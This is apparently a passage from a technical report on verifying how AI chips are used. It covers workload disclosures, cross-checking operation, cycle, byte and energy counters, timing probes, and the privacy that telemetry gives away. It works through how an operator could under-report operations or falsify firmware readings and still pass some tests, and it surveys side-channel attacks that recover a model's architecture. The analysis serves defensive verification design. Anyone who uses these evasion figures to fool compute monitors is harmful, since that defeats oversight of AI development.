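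Telling training from serving and other work probably requires companies to declare what their chips are doing. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log the chip-hours, time and purpose of every workload. For serving, the log would also record the model, the number of tokens and whether the output feeds into training. They classify generating text for reinforcement learning as internal inference, separate from serving customers. An outside auditor would check the totals that each company publishes.

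Dean and Larsen admit that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown in AI development, but think additional measures could keep the error to about 6% even under considerable pressure to cheat. In *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, Lifland (2026) argues that nearly every restriction on AI research short of switching off the chips depends on verified disclosures of how compute is allocated. Without them, a company could do the prohibited work on chips that nobody effectively monitors. A meter can support these disclosures by establishing the total that the declared workloads must add up to, but it can't show that the company categorized each workload correctly.

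### Verifying only serving, or training as well

Some researchers would avoid much of this difficulty by banning training on monitored chips altogether. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) distinguishes inference-only verification, which establishes that the chips only serve permitted models, from training verification, which checks that training stays within agreed limits, such as a maximum number of operations. Lui considers training verification arguably more demanding technically, but it would allow some training to continue.

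The case for starting with serving is that its outputs are easier to check. The verifier can re-run a random sample of answers with the permitted model and compare the results. The operator could instead supply a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that a calculation was correct without revealing the data behind it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* adds physical restrictions, such as wiping the chips' memory every few minutes so that new weights can't accumulate. It estimates that any one of several such measures would probably make training infeasible with current algorithms, and that developing algorithms to get around them would take at least a year.

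A rough calculation shows how these restrictions could work together. Suppose each rack can send only 10 MB/s. The reference model's weights take up 0.5 TB at 8 bits each, so sending them would take 14 hours. With the compression used for Covenant-72B, an update would shrink to about 14 GB and take 23 minutes to send. A bandwidth limit alone would still allow slow training, but a memory wipe every five minutes would erase the update before the rack had finished sending it.

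Reinforcement learning is a weak point of the serving-only approach. A monitored data centre could generate answers with a permitted model, and the operator could train on them at a secret site. Every answer would pass the check, because the permitted model did produce it. By the estimates above, generating the answers would take most of the chip-hours, so the secret site would need only a fraction of the total. The verifier would have to control where the answers go as well as how the chips produce them.

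Lui objects to putting all or most technical and political effort into serving-only verification, but not to the method itself. The disagreement is partly about order, since the AI 2040 plan that Lui discusses would begin with serving and add verified training later. Neither approach is ready. In the overview *Recent work on AI workload verification*, David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, concludes that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites.

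The two approaches need different things from a meter. If all training is forbidden, the verifier doesn't need to know the size of a run, but it has to account for nearly every operation. Serving the reference model takes about 10^12 operations per token, so an operator that declares 12.5 trillion tokens can explain 1.25 × 10^25 operations, plus an allowance for attention and padding. If the counter shows 2 × 10^25, the verifier has to ask the operator to explain most of the difference. If the verifier didn't know the number format, its estimate could be off by a factor of two, which would hide more than 10^25 operations. This approach therefore needs a direct count of operations, with subtotals by format.

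For training verification, the meter has to add up one model's operations over many months and several clusters, including those used to generate text for reinforcement learning, while leaving out unrelated customers' work. That requires a record of which chips worked on which declared run. This is the harder job, but it is the one existing laws call for. They regulate large training runs without banning them, and a regulator couldn't learn the size of the original training run from proof that a data centre only serves models.

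## Checking one counter against another

Whether an agreement bans training or only limits it, the verifier has to rely on an operation count from a chip that the operator may control. The verifier can check that count against the chip's readings for cycles, bytes and energy. All four come from the same work, so a false figure for one may not fit the others.

### Tests from physics and chip design

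Some limits hold whatever the chip is doing:

active cycles ≤ clock speed × elapsed time

operations ≤ active cycles × operations per cycle

bytes ≤ bandwidth × elapsed time

A tensor core can't be active for more cycles than its clock has produced. The number of multipliers limits how many operations the tensor cores can do in each cycle. On an H100, the limit is 4,096 BF16 operations per cycle in each of the chip's 132 cores, which each contain several tensor cores. The memory interface has a fixed number of wires, which together carry at most 3.35 TB/s.

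The reference run lasts 7.7 × 10^6 seconds. In that time an H100 could perform at most 7.6 × 10^21 BF16 operations and move at most 2.6 × 10^19 bytes to and from memory. If a chip in the run performs 300 operations per byte it moves, it reaches about 40% of both limits.

Ceilings like these catch only counts that are too high. If the chip reported four times as many operations as it performed, the total would be 1.2 × 10^22, which is impossible in BF16 but possible in FP8. To catch a count that is too low, the verifier needs ratios that have a known normal range.

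Operations per active cycle should be almost constant, because each tensor instruction performs a fixed number of operations in a fixed number of cycles. Padding raises both counts together, and Pedersen and colleagues found little other error on the H100. Once the verifier knows the number format, it can probably require the two counts to agree within a few per cent.

The chip's circuits set a minimum energy per operation, but the upper limit is much looser. The number of operations per byte depends mostly on software and caches, so the verifier has to learn the normal range from similar workloads.

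### A chip that reports a quarter of its operations

Suppose an H100 in the reference run reports 7.6 × 10^20 operations instead of 3.05 × 10^21, while its other readings remain accurate. If every chip did the same, the cluster's total would be 2.5 × 10^25, well below the American threshold.

| Test | True count | False count | Allowed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active cycles, as a share of clock × time | 40% | 40% | At most 100% | Passes |
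| Operations, as a share of BF16 peak × time | 40% | 10% | At most 100% | Passes |
| Bytes, as a share of bandwidth × time | 39% | 39% | At most 100% | Passes |
| Operations per active cycle, per core | 4,096 | 1,024 | About 4,096 in BF16 | Fails |
| Energy per operation | 1.8 pJ | 7.1 pJ | 1.8 to 5 pJ in published training runs | Fails |
| Operations per byte | 300 | 75 | Not well known | Unclear |

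The cycle test is by far the most sensitive. Its main weakness is that it depends on knowing which number format the chip used. TF32 runs at half the speed of BF16, so a verifier that accepted an unproven claim to be using TF32 would miss a count that was half the true figure, though it would still notice one that was a quarter of it.

If the cycle count is false too, the verifier has to fall back on energy. How much the operator can then leave out depends on the highest energy per operation that the verifier allows:

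smallest share that passes = true energy per operation ÷ highest allowed energy per operation

| Highest energy allowed | Where the figure comes from | Smallest share that passes | Cluster total reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.19 pJ | Most expensive FP16 multiplication on an A100 | 81% | 8.1 × 10^25 |
| 5 pJ | Highest of the published training runs | 35% | 3.5 × 10^25 |
| 12 pJ | Serving at 600 W and 5% utilisation | 15% | 1.5 × 10^25 |
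| 19.5 pJ | Most expensive FP32 multiplication on an A100 | 9% | 0.9 × 10^25 |

The false report therefore goes unnoticed if the limit is above 7.1 pJ, as it would have to be for a verifier that must allow for serving. But the strictest limit in the table would flag the honest training of Apertus 70B, at 2.7 pJ with overheads.

The byte test is even weaker. Serving performs about 24 operations per byte by the earlier estimates, so a ratio of 75 could come from a mixture of serving and training. If the run's true ratio were 1,250, the false ratio would be about 310, which looks like ordinary training.

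Testing the readings together is more effective than testing each one alone. A chip could really reach 10% utilisation by training for a seventh of the time and serving for the rest. By the same estimates, it would draw about 610 W and use 60% of its memory bandwidth. The chip in the example draws 700 W and uses 39%, so that mix of work doesn't explain its readings. But these differences are small enough that the verifier would need good measurements of real services before relying on them.

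### When one compromise changes every reading

If all of the readings pass through the same firmware, and someone alters it to report each one at a quarter of its true value, energy per operation returns to 1.8 pJ, operations per byte return to 300, and the cycle test passes. The readings plausibly describe a chip that was mostly idle and drew 175 W on average. Adding more counters behind the same firmware would not help.

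A single outside reading of the server's power would reveal the false readings. A server with eight of these chips draws about 7.7 kW, and its false readings leave 4.2 kW of that unexplained. The number of independent routes by which readings reach the verifier therefore matters more than the number of counters.

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) also argues for several independent sources, since an attacker would have to falsify all of them. It suggests power as a cross-check because power is difficult to fake without physical changes. But if energy is the only independent reading, the operator can still falsify the operation, cycle and byte counts together and leave the energy reading unaltered. The verifier then has only the energy test, with its wide range. Baker and colleagues similarly see no simple way to deduce how fast a chip is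 computing from sensors outside it.

### Where a reading can be rooted

A reading starts in a circuit on the chip and usually passes through firmware, a driver and the host computer before it reaches the verifier. The component that the verifier has to trust is called the reading's root, and a digital signature protects the reading only after it leaves the root. O'Gara and colleagues warn that a secure cryptographic module can work perfectly and still produce a worthless result if its input was already corrupt.

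| Root | What the verifier must trust | What exists today |
|---|---|---|
| Driver software | Whoever runs the host computer | Counters on current chips |
| Signed firmware | The chip maker, and the chip's resistance to physical attack | Secure boot and signed device reports, but no firmware that vouches for a compute meter |
| Guarantee processor in a sealed enclosure | The processor's design, its enclosure and its access to the chip | A power-measuring prototype; no complete system |
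| External meter | The meter, its seal and the wiring | Electricity meters and current probes |

Driver software is a poor source of trusted readings when the operator owns the machine, because users can control and reset ordinary performance counters. It may be good enough for a cloud company that reads its tenants' chips. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes that cloud companies calculate each customer's operations from peak speed, utilisation, active time and the number of chips, compare the result with the chip-hours they billed, and report to the US Commerce Department twice a year. Billing records are a useful independent check on time and chip numbers, but they can't confirm utilisation. In the worked example, the operation count would be a quarter of the true figure even though the bill was correct.

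**Signed firmware** is harder to alter. With secure boot, a chip runs only firmware that its maker has signed, and rollback protection stops it from accepting an older version. Ansari notes that the H100 already has secure boot and keys that the manufacturer fuses into the chip. Petrie and Aarne cite a report that each NVIDIA chip contains 10 to 40 small control processors, some of which can access everything on the chip. New firmware could in principle turn one of these into a meter. But Kimpson and colleagues write that tamper-resistant read paths and monitoring firmware that can prove its own integrity don't exist yet. Auditors would also struggle to check firmware on a chip whose design is secret.

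A **guarantee processor** is a separate, simpler chip that checks what the AI chip does. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose making its design public and sealing it in an enclosure with the AI chip, where it would sit between that chip and the outside world. Tampering would erase its secret keys. They are confident that some version is feasible, but expect early versions to compromise on security.

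If the guarantee processor only collected the AI chip's own counters, it would pass on any errors in them. Petrie and Aarne propose that it also recompute a random part of the chip's results as an independent check. They estimate that repeating the work of one core on a Blackwell chip would take about 1/192 of that chip's computing power.

Ansari points out that a lone guarantee processor is also a single point of failure. One remedy in Petrie and Aarne's study is to use three processors from different manufacturers and accept the majority result. The enclosure may be harder to design. Sealed enclosures have protected cryptographic processors for decades, but AI chips give off up to 1,200 W of heat, which has to escape without creating an opening for tampering.

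**An external meter** is the only root in the table that a verifier could buy and install now without changing the chip. But Kimpson and colleagues took their energy figures from the A100's internal counter, and they expect a meter on the power supply to widen the range the verifier has to allow.

### Timing the chip's answers

Monfared and colleagues looked for signs of activity that would be useful even if the operator controlled both the host computer and the chip. In their February 2026 study, the verifier sends the chip a task with fresh random numbers, checks the answer and measures how long the chip took, without reading any counters. A chip that is busy with other work should answer late.

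| Probe | Task | Part of the chip it tests | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search puzzle | Try inputs until a hash meets a target | General units and memory | T4, an older NVIDIA chip |
| Sequential puzzle | Square large numbers repeatedly, each step using the last result | General units | T4 |
| Matrix puzzle | Multiply large matrices | Tensor cores | H100 |
| Memory test | Hash a large block of stored data | High-bandwidth memory | H100 |

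The matrix puzzle comes closest to measuring training capacity. Its matrices have 32,768 rows and columns, so one multiplication takes 7 × 10^13 operations, or about 0.07 seconds at the H100's BF16 peak. To check that A × B = C, the verifier picks a random vector v and compares A × (B × v) with C × v. A wrong answer passes each comparison with a probability of at most one half, so it passes five with a probability of at most 1 in 32. Five comparisons take about 1/2,200 as many operations as the original multiplication.

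Language models running on the same chip delayed the answers, and larger models delayed them more. But the time needed to solve the search and matrix puzzles depends on luck as well as speed, so a single slow answer is weak evidence that the chip is doing other work. The verifier has to average the times over many rounds and compare that average with a limit. Solving times vary much less for sequential puzzles.

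The memory test gave the clearest result. In 550 trials with a 60 GB block, the answer took over 350 milliseconds longer when the data was in the host's memory than when it was on the H100. The team also ran a 72-billion-parameter language model that was too big to share the chip's memory with the block. Part of the block moved to the host, which the team could detect from the delay.

The team measured the effects on power use and model speed over ten minutes while a language model was running. The three puzzles increased power use, and the search and sequential puzzles noticeably slowed the model. The memory test, which ran at random times within two-minute periods, had almost no effect on power use or speed. Its drawback is that it occupies memory, so it suits chips that are supposed to be idle or lightly used.

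In principle, the matrix puzzle could expose the false report in the worked example. A chip at 10% utilisation should have about 90% of its tensor capacity free, whereas the real chip has about 60%. A puzzle that needed 75% would distinguish the two cases, but it would take up most of the chip while it ran, so the verifier could use it only in short, random tests.

Monfared and colleagues set no formal thresholds and report no rates of false alarms or missed activity. A late answer shows that something was using the chip, but not how many operations it performed or whether it was training. They also tried to identify the hardware from small rounding differences in its arithmetic, which can distinguish different chip models but not two chips of the same model.

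### False alarms and how to set the limits

Honest operators will fail some of these tests. The table gives the likely effect of several ordinary causes.

| Honest cause | Operations per cycle | Energy per operation | Operations per byte |
|---|---|---|---|
| Throttling from heat or a power limit | No change | Small change | Little change |
| New software that fuses several steps | No change | Slightly lower | Higher, sometimes more than double |
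| Switch from BF16 to FP8 | Doubles | Lower | Higher |
| A network fault that leaves chips waiting | No change | Higher | Little change |
| Poorly calibrated power sensor | No change | Up to about 5% off | No change |

Operations per cycle change only with the number format, so the verifier can set a tight limit there. For energy, a fixed limit per operation would penalise operators whose chips are waiting. Kimpson and colleagues use a limit that allows separately for work and overhead:

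highest honest energy = highest cost per operation × reported operations + highest overhead power × time

With their A100 values of 2.19 pJ and 101 W, the false report in the example could account for at most 2.5 × 10^9 J, less than half of the 5.4 × 10^9 J the chip used. The smallest share that passes is now 69%. The limit is looser than a flat 2.19 pJ, but it allows for idle time. It would still flag honest serving, which uses a lot of energy to move data, so the verifier needs a separate limit for each type of work it has confirmed.

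A verifier can also set limits from recordings of permitted work. Kimpson set the alarm threshold for the current probe so that 5% of windows in a calibration recording exceeded it. Varying this share from 1% to 10% made little difference, because hidden training scored far above permitted work. The monitor still caught every hidden episode, with at most four false alarms on the test recordings of idling and none on those of text generation. Cross-checks between counters will probably be more sensitive to the choice of limit, since true and false readings can be much closer together.

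In a large cluster, even a low error rate produces many false alarms. If 5% of an honest operator's readings fell outside the limits, each round of checks would flag about 1,600 of the reference run's 32,768 chips. Requiring three failures in five consecutive readings would cut that to about 40 if the errors were independent, but many aren't. A bad sensor produces the same error every time, and a new kernel affects thousands of chips at once. Comparing a chip with its neighbours on the same job would help to identify a bad sensor, but not a change that affects the whole cluster.

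The response should depend on which test failed. A reading above a physical ceiling means that the meter is faulty or false, or that the verifier has the wrong specification, so an immediate inspection is reasonable. If a reading is only outside a normal range, the verifier should first ask for an explanation. The verifier could also run a matrix multiplication with a known number of operations and check that the counters rise by the right amount, although this shows only that they work during the test.

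Operators may not want to reveal their software to explain an alarm. Petrie and Aarne suggest that a developer could instead reproduce the false alarm with a small, harmless workload. When comparing against a declared total, the verifier also has to allow for honest recomputation.

### Which readings are hardest to falsify

The ranking below is a judgement of how hard each reading would be to falsify for an owner that controls its machines but not the verifier's sealed equipment. It does not cover how closely each reading follows the size of a training run.

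| Rank, hardest first | Quantity | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Energy | A sealed meter can measure it outside the chip |
| 2 | Running time | The verifier can count chips and watch their power, but may mistake idle chips for busy ones |
| 3 | Bytes between servers | The verifier can attach its own taps, but they miss traffic inside a server |
| 4 | Active cycles | Only the chip can count them, though time and energy limit a false figure |
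| 5 | Operations | As for active cycles, but the reading also depends on a correct record of number formats |
| 6 | Memory traffic | Only the chip can count it, and honest values vary widely |
| 7 | Memory occupancy | Software decides how much memory to reserve, and the timing test can check only part of it |

Energy ranks first mainly because an operator would struggle to understate it, though they could easily overstate it. Active cycles and operations would rank higher if chips had fixed counters and a working guarantee processor, because the owner could then no longer use its own software to alter the counts.

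The order is different for a tenant of an honest cloud company, who can change a reading only by changing the work. Operations are the hardest quantity for the tenant to lower, because training the model requires them. The tenant can halve its active cycles by switching from BF16 to FP8, and reduce bytes between servers with a larger batch or compressed gradients.

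## What each counter reveals about customers

A meter that nobody can falsify may still reveal more than a customer wants a regulator, a cloud company or a competitor to know. How much it reveals depends on what else the person reading it knows. The estimates below assume that this person has ordinary engineering knowledge, knows the type of chip and sees one total for the whole period.

### One total on its own

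Running time mostly reveals how much a customer spent. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, the reference run's 70 million chip-hours would cost $140 million. A cloud company already knows that figure because it bills the customer, but a competitor of the customer would learn something from it.

An operation total reveals more, especially about serving. If a model's weights are public, anyone can look up its size and use it to convert operations into tokens. For a public model the size of the reference model, 1.25 × 10^25 serving operations correspond to about 12.5 trillion tokens.

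For training, the total operation count reveals only the product of the number of parameters (N) and the number of training tokens (D). A reader could guess the split from the common rule of thumb of 20 training tokens per parameter. For 10^26 operations, this gives about 910 billion parameters, nearly twice the reference model's true size. But many developers would consider the total itself sensitive.

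Subtotals by number format also reveal part of the training recipe. For the mixed run on GB200s described earlier, they would show that the developer did 60% of the work in NVFP4, in a run far larger than any public one in that format. Competitors would learn that 4-bit training was worth trying at that scale. O'Gara and colleagues worry about this kind of leak because developers who learn of a rival's breakthrough can copy it and may then race harder.

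Energy reveals business volume less precisely. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* used the running energy total on NVIDIA chips to calculate the energy used per request and per token. A competitor could do the same for a similar model, then divide a customer's total serving energy by the energy per token to estimate how many tokens it processed. At 12 J per token, the 42 GWh that the reference cluster would use for serving corresponds to 12.5 trillion tokens. This estimate would be rough, given how much the energy per operation varies.

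The memory and link readings reveal little by themselves. The same average memory occupancy could come from one large model or many copies of a small one. Memory traffic and bytes sent between chips depend on choices, such as the batch size, that whoever reads the counters doesn't know.

### Several totals together

Running time and operations together give the utilisation, which neither total gives alone. For a service, they also give the cost per token. If the serving cluster took 70 million chip-hours to process 12.5 trillion tokens, serving cost about $11 per million tokens at the assumed rental price. A competitor could compare that with the published price to estimate the profit margin.

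The ratio of operations to memory traffic shows how many requests a service handles at once. With 16-bit weights, generating text takes about one operation per byte for each request in the batch. The serving cluster's 24 operations per byte therefore suggest batches of at least 24 requests, and probably more, because reading each request's cache adds traffic.

Bytes between chips are the most revealing addition. The earlier formula for gradient traffic can be turned round:

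tokens per copy per step ≈ operations × bytes per gradient ÷ (3 × network bytes)

The reference run sends about 1.1 × 10^21 bytes between servers, including a little pipeline traffic. With 16-bit gradients, the formula gives about 61,000 tokens, close to the true 62,500.

NVLink traffic can even reveal the model's width, the number of values that represent each token. A standard layer of width w has about 12w² parameters. If eight chips share each layer, every chip performs 6 × 12w² ÷ 8 = 9w² operations per token and sends 14w bytes over NVLink. The width is then

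w ≈ (14 ÷ 9) × operations ÷ NVLink bytes

w ≈ 1.56 × (3.05 × 10^21) ÷ (3.0 × 10^17) ≈ 16,000

The true width is 16,384. A reader who guesses 120 to 160 layers would estimate 370 to 490 billion parameters, and could then use the 6ND rule to calculate the number of training tokens.

This calculation assumes a dense model, 16-bit traffic and eight-way tensor parallelism. The answer would be wrong for a mixture-of-experts model or an unusual set-up, and the reader couldn't detect the error from the two totals alone. But an engineer at a rival company could try the few most common set-ups and see which gave a plausible model.

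The existing NVLink counters would be enough for this. According to *NVBleed* (2025), a study of leaks through NVLink, one counter gives the total bytes a GPU has received over all its links, and AMD offers similar readings.

### What researchers have recovered

Security researchers have recovered much more detail by recording how readings change while a model runs. *Rendered Insecure* (Naghibijouybari, Neupane and colleagues, 2018) ran a spy program on the same NVIDIA GPU as a small neural network in training. The spy program could read only its own performance counters, but the two programs competed for memory and caches, so the network's activity changed those readings. A classifier identified the size of the network's input layer, which ranged from 64 to 65,536 neurons, with 88.6% precision. Most of the useful counters measured memory or cache traffic.

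*Confidential Computing on Heterogeneous CPU-GPU Systems* (2024), a survey, describes an attack on a GPU that customers in separate virtual machines took turns using. The attacker used performance counters to recover the types of layers in another customer's neural network and their hyperparameters, which are design settings such as layer widths.

An attacker may not need access to the machine's software. In *Can one hear the shape of a neural network?*, Maia, Xiao and colleagues (2021) placed a $3 magnetic sensor within a few millimetres of a GPU's power cable. They could reconstruct the order, types and dimensions of a neural network's layers from a single batch of inputs of known size, even for an image model with 101 layers. Their method worked best when first trained on the same type of GPU.

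Xiao, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, did something similar with a radio antenna several metres away. Their system identified layers with 97.6% accuracy and hyperparameters with 94.0% on five consumer GPUs running 260 network designs that were not in its training data. It worked through a concrete wall and at up to six metres, but at seven metres its accuracy for layers fell to 42.3%. Because the radio signal partly follows the chip's memory accesses, which depend on the network's design, the team could train most of the system on recordings of memory reads and writes.

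Ordinary power and temperature readings can reveal details of a customer's model if the attacker has a list of candidate models. In *Energon*, Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues (2025) took these readings seven times a second for two minutes while an NVIDIA A40 ran language models with up to about 3 billion parameters. Their classifier identified which of four model families was running with 89% accuracy on average. Within two of the families, it determined the number of layers or attention heads with 100% accuracy. Running other programs on the chip at the same time barely reduced its accuracy at identifying families.

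The test that produced the perfect scores was easy, because the classifier only had to choose among two or four models it had been trained on. Someone reading the counter could probably use this method to tell which public model a cloud customer was running, but it wouldn't reveal an unpublished design. The radio attack is a greater concern for developers with secret designs, if those designs use familiar types of layers.

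None of these studies recovered a model's weights or tested a model spread over many chips. Xiao and colleagues expect that separating the signals of several GPUs would take several antennas. All the attacks relied on many readings during a run, so they don't show that a single total would reveal a model's layers.

### Is telemetry "content-agnostic"?

Rahman and Tajdari call the nine readings in their training detector "content-agnostic" and privacy-preserving because collecting them requires no access to weights, training data or hyperparameters. The monitor doesn't read private content, but somebody could still work out private information from its readings.

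Maia and colleagues' magnetic signal was strictly content-agnostic, because it depended on the kind of operation and the size of the input, not on the values the chip was multiplying. It still revealed the network's design. Power and temperature, the two readings that Chaudhuri and colleagues used, are also among the nine readings, although Rahman and Tajdari took them only once a second. Rahman and Tajdari also report that their classifier learned to recognise the traffic of sharded training, which reveals something about a developer's method.

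Counter readings can also expose what people do with a chip. Naghibijouybari and colleagues used GPU counters to identify, with 93% precision, which of 200 websites a browser was opening. They could also time a user's keystrokes from changes in GPU memory use. Their monitoring program had no direct access to the web pages or the keystrokes.

The data can fairly be called "content-agnostic", but that is a poor guarantee of privacy. Reporting one total per quarter protects customers much better than reporting a reading every second, but it still reveals their business volume.

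### Why chip makers restrict access to counters

These attacks give chip makers a good reason to restrict performance counters. After Naghibijouybari and colleagues reported their findings, NVIDIA planned a patch that would let administrators turn off ordinary users' access to the counters. According to Chaudhuri and colleagues, newer chips often disable the counters or require administrator rights to read them.

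Power and temperature readings are harder to restrict because the sensors measure the whole chip, even when several customers share it. NVIDIA told Chaudhuri and colleagues that operators should disable this telemetry for more sensitive uses, including confidential computing and chips divided by its Multi-Instance GPU feature. Confidential computing uses hardware to hide a customer's data from the cloud company while the chip processes it.

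Operators don't always follow this advice. In an access test for *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026), a program without administrator rights could read the power draw of an entire A100, even though it had only a small slice of the chip with 10 GB of memory.

Turning off all telemetry would defeat the purpose of a compute meter, since the customers with the most valuable models are the most likely to use confidential computing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that secure meters could pass their readings to a program inside the chip's protected environment, and the program could then certify them. No one else could read the detailed counters, and only the agreed total would leave the chip. O'Gara and colleagues also warn that the risk of leaks grows as a monitor gains access to more of the chip's resources.

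Rounding the readings would help too. When Naghibijouybari and colleagues rounded memory readings up in steps of 8 MB, the precision of their website attack fell to about 7% on 50 sites, where guessing would score 2%. They didn't test this defence on neural networks. In the width calculation above, a 10% error in each total could change the estimated width by about 22% and the number of parameters per layer by about 50%, which would hide the exact design but not the rough size.

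### Ranking the counters

The table ranks the candidates by how much they reveal to an outsider, with 1 revealing the most. The ranks are judgements based on the inferences above.

| Counter | Alone | Added to an operation total | What separate totals for each chip add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operations by format | 1 | 2 | Which layers the developer kept in higher precision |
| Operations | 2 | – | Which chips probably worked on the same job |
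| Running time | 3 | 5 | How the company divides its chips among jobs |
| Energy | 4 | 6 | Much the same as running time |
| Memory occupancy | 5 | 4 | Clues to the size of each model copy |
| Bytes between chips | 6 | 1 | How the developer grouped the chips |
| Memory traffic | 7 | 3 | Which chips read prompts and which generate text |

Operations rank high on their own because they measure the customer's activity directly. Bytes sent between chips rank sixth on their own but first when the reader already has an operation total, because the ratio of bytes to operations depends on the model's design. Energy adds little to an operation total. Running time would rank last both ways for a cloud company, which already knows how long its customers rent the chips.

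Separate totals for each chip reveal more than cluster totals because different chips often hold different layers. Suppose the developer of the reference run did most of the work in FP8 but kept the last 16 of the 160 layers in BF16. The cluster's subtotals would show only that about 10% of the operations were in BF16. Subtotals for each chip would also show where in the model the developer used BF16, because the last pipeline group would have worked entirely in BF16 and the one before it about 60% in BF16.

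Per-chip totals can also help a reader estimate the model's size. If 2,048 of the 32,768 chips show that distinctive pattern, the reader can infer 16 pipeline groups. With eight chips sharing each layer, a copy of the model takes 128 chips. At 16 bytes per parameter, 128 chips with 80 GB each could hold at most 640 billion parameters, 28% above the true figure. This limit would be wrong if the developer had sharded the optimiser's data.

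Cross-checks make a reading harder to falsify, but they also reduce privacy, because a verifier who compares operations with bytes gets the ratios that reveal the most about customers. Comparing operations with active cycles is an exception, because it reveals little beyond the number format. For the other cross-checks, a guarantee processor could compare the readings itself and release only the operation total and the test results.

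## Running totals or a record over time

The designer also has to decide how often the meter stores a reading. Frequent readings help a verifier tell what kind of work a chip did, but they reveal more about the customer than an occasional total.

### Four designs

| Design | Question it can answer | What the chip needs |
|---|---|---|
| One lifetime total | How much work has the chip ever done? | A counter that keeps its value without power |
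| Totals read at each inspection | How much has it done since the last inspection? | The same counter |
| Fixed bins (hour, day or week) | Were many chips busy during the same weeks? | A clock and a little storage as well |
| Second-by-second traces | Was the chip training or serving? | An accurate clock and far more storage |

A lifetime total has no dates, so a second-hand chip's total would include its previous owner's work. Subtracting one inspection's reading from the next excludes that earlier work, and the chip needs no clock because the inspector notes the date. Bins, which record the work done in each period, also show when work happened between inspections. With bins for the same dates from every chip, the verifier can see whether thousands of chips started and stopped together, but not whether they worked on the same model.

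### What each interval shows of the reference run

The volumes in this table are for 32,768 chips over 89 days, with nine readings per chip, as in Rahman and Tajdari's detector, and eight bytes per value.

| Interval | Values | Size | What is visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| One second | 2.3 trillion | 18 TB | The rhythm of the training steps |
| One hour | 630 million | 5 GB | Starts, stops and long interruptions |
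| One day | 26 million | 210 MB | A plateau of 89 days |
| One week | 3.8 million | 31 MB | A plateau of about 12 weeks |
| One total per reading | 295,000 | 2.4 MB | No timing |

A training step lasts 3.7 seconds, so one-second readings sample each step three or four times and show the chip alternating between heavy and light work. An hourly bin adds up about 970 steps, which hides this alternation, but it would still show whether a chip's load stayed steady through the night or varied with its customers' working hours. Daily bins would show each chip performing about 3.4 × 10^19 operations a day for 89 days, with all the chips starting and finishing together.

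The whole cluster would produce the 2.3 trillion values at about 2.4 MB per second, which any data centre's network can carry. Current probes would produce far more data. With one probe per chip, sampling at the rate Kimpson used (about 200,000 two-byte samples a second), the total would be about 100 PB over the run.

Compression might shrink the traces. *The effect of data granularity on load data compression*, a study of electricity meters, found that existing methods suit high-resolution data but not low-resolution data, and that whole-household readings barely compress at most resolutions. The trace from a chip that repeats the same step two million times may compress better, but someone would have to test this.

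### Two chips with the same total

Two H100s can have the same lifetime total, 3.05 × 10^21 operations, after very different use. One might have spent 89 days in the reference run at 40% utilisation and otherwise been idle, while the other served customers at a steady 5% for 712 days.

Bins separate the two chips if they are narrow enough. The difficulty is that a training run can start in the middle of a bin. In the worst case, the run falls equally into two wide bins, and neither contains more than 44.5 days of it. The lowest average utilisation that the training chip could show in its busiest bin is therefore

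40%, for bins of up to 44.5 days

40% × 44.5 ÷ bin width in days, for wider bins

| Bin width | Training chip's busiest bin, worst case | Serving chip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 40% | 5% |
| 7 days | 40% | 5% |
| 30 days | 40% | 5% |
| 90 days | 20% | 5% |
| 180 days | 10% | 5% |
| 365 days | 5% | 5% |

The two chips become indistinguishable at a bin width of 356 days, so annual totals might not show the difference. Annual inspections might not reveal it either, because the time between two inspections is effectively one year-long bin.

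In principle, any bin narrower than 356 days separates these chips, but only if the serving chip's utilisation is perfectly steady, which is unrealistic. A service that ran at 20% utilisation for one busy quarter would look like a training run split between two quarters. Bins of 44 days or less avoid this because at least one of them lies entirely within the run and records its full rate. A month is a sensible upper limit on bin width for runs of this length, and week-long bins would also detect runs of two weeks or more.

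### Evidence from household electricity meters

Researchers have studied the effect of the recording interval on privacy most thoroughly in household electricity meters. Very frequent readings can reveal a lot. *Smart Meter Privacy with Renewable Energy and an Energy Storage Device* (2017) notes that electricity use can disclose working hours, possible illnesses and which television channel someone is watching.

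Eibl and Engel (2015) found in *Influence of Data Granularity on Smart Meter Privacy* that an appliance becomes harder to detect once the interval between readings exceeds half the time the appliance is on. A kettle that boils for three minutes would need a reading every minute and a half. The 44.5-day limit for the training run follows the same logic, since it is half of 89 days.

Electricity readings taken at long intervals can still reveal some of the appliances in a home. In *Appliance Detection Using Very Low-Frequency Smart Meter Time Series*, Petralia, Charpentier and colleagues (2023) tested 11 classifiers on five collections of meter data. From a year of half-hourly readings, the best classifier could tell fairly well which French homes had a water heater, scoring 0.84 out of 1. Kettles were much harder to detect, with an average score of 0.45. Moving from one-minute to half-hourly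 readings lowered scores by almost 0.1 overall and by 0.2 for kettles. *BMI* (2020), a study of fuel poverty, states that half-hourly readings show when people are at home but give no reliable information about appliances, which seems too reassuring given these results.

*The Impact of Temporal Granularity on Socio-Demographic Inference from Household Load Profiles* (Radovanovic, Schirl and colleagues, 2026) covers the widest range of intervals. The researchers trained classifiers on a year of data from 1,208 homes in Upper Austria to infer eight facts about a household from any one week of readings. They measured success with a correlation score, where 0 means guessing and 1 means perfect prediction.

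For three of the facts (a heat pump, an apartment and a home of more than 100 square metres), the score fell from about 0.65 with readings every 15 minutes to 0.36 with a single total for the week. Nearly all of the decline came between hourly readings and daily totals.

Some facts were also easier than others to infer from long intervals. The size of a home remained fairly easy to infer, because a large home uses more electricity even when its use is lowest. Owning a swimming pool was harder to infer, because the best clues were patterns within the day, such as use at night.

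The pattern probably carries over to AI chips, though these scores don't. Long intervals still show the size of a run, but identifying the type of work requires short ones. A verifier that only wants to find large runs can therefore use daily or weekly intervals and preserve much of its customers' privacy. The household results also suggest that lengthening the interval slightly may not protect anyone, so a designer should test how much a proposed interval reveals.

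### Histograms, peak windows and data kept on the chip

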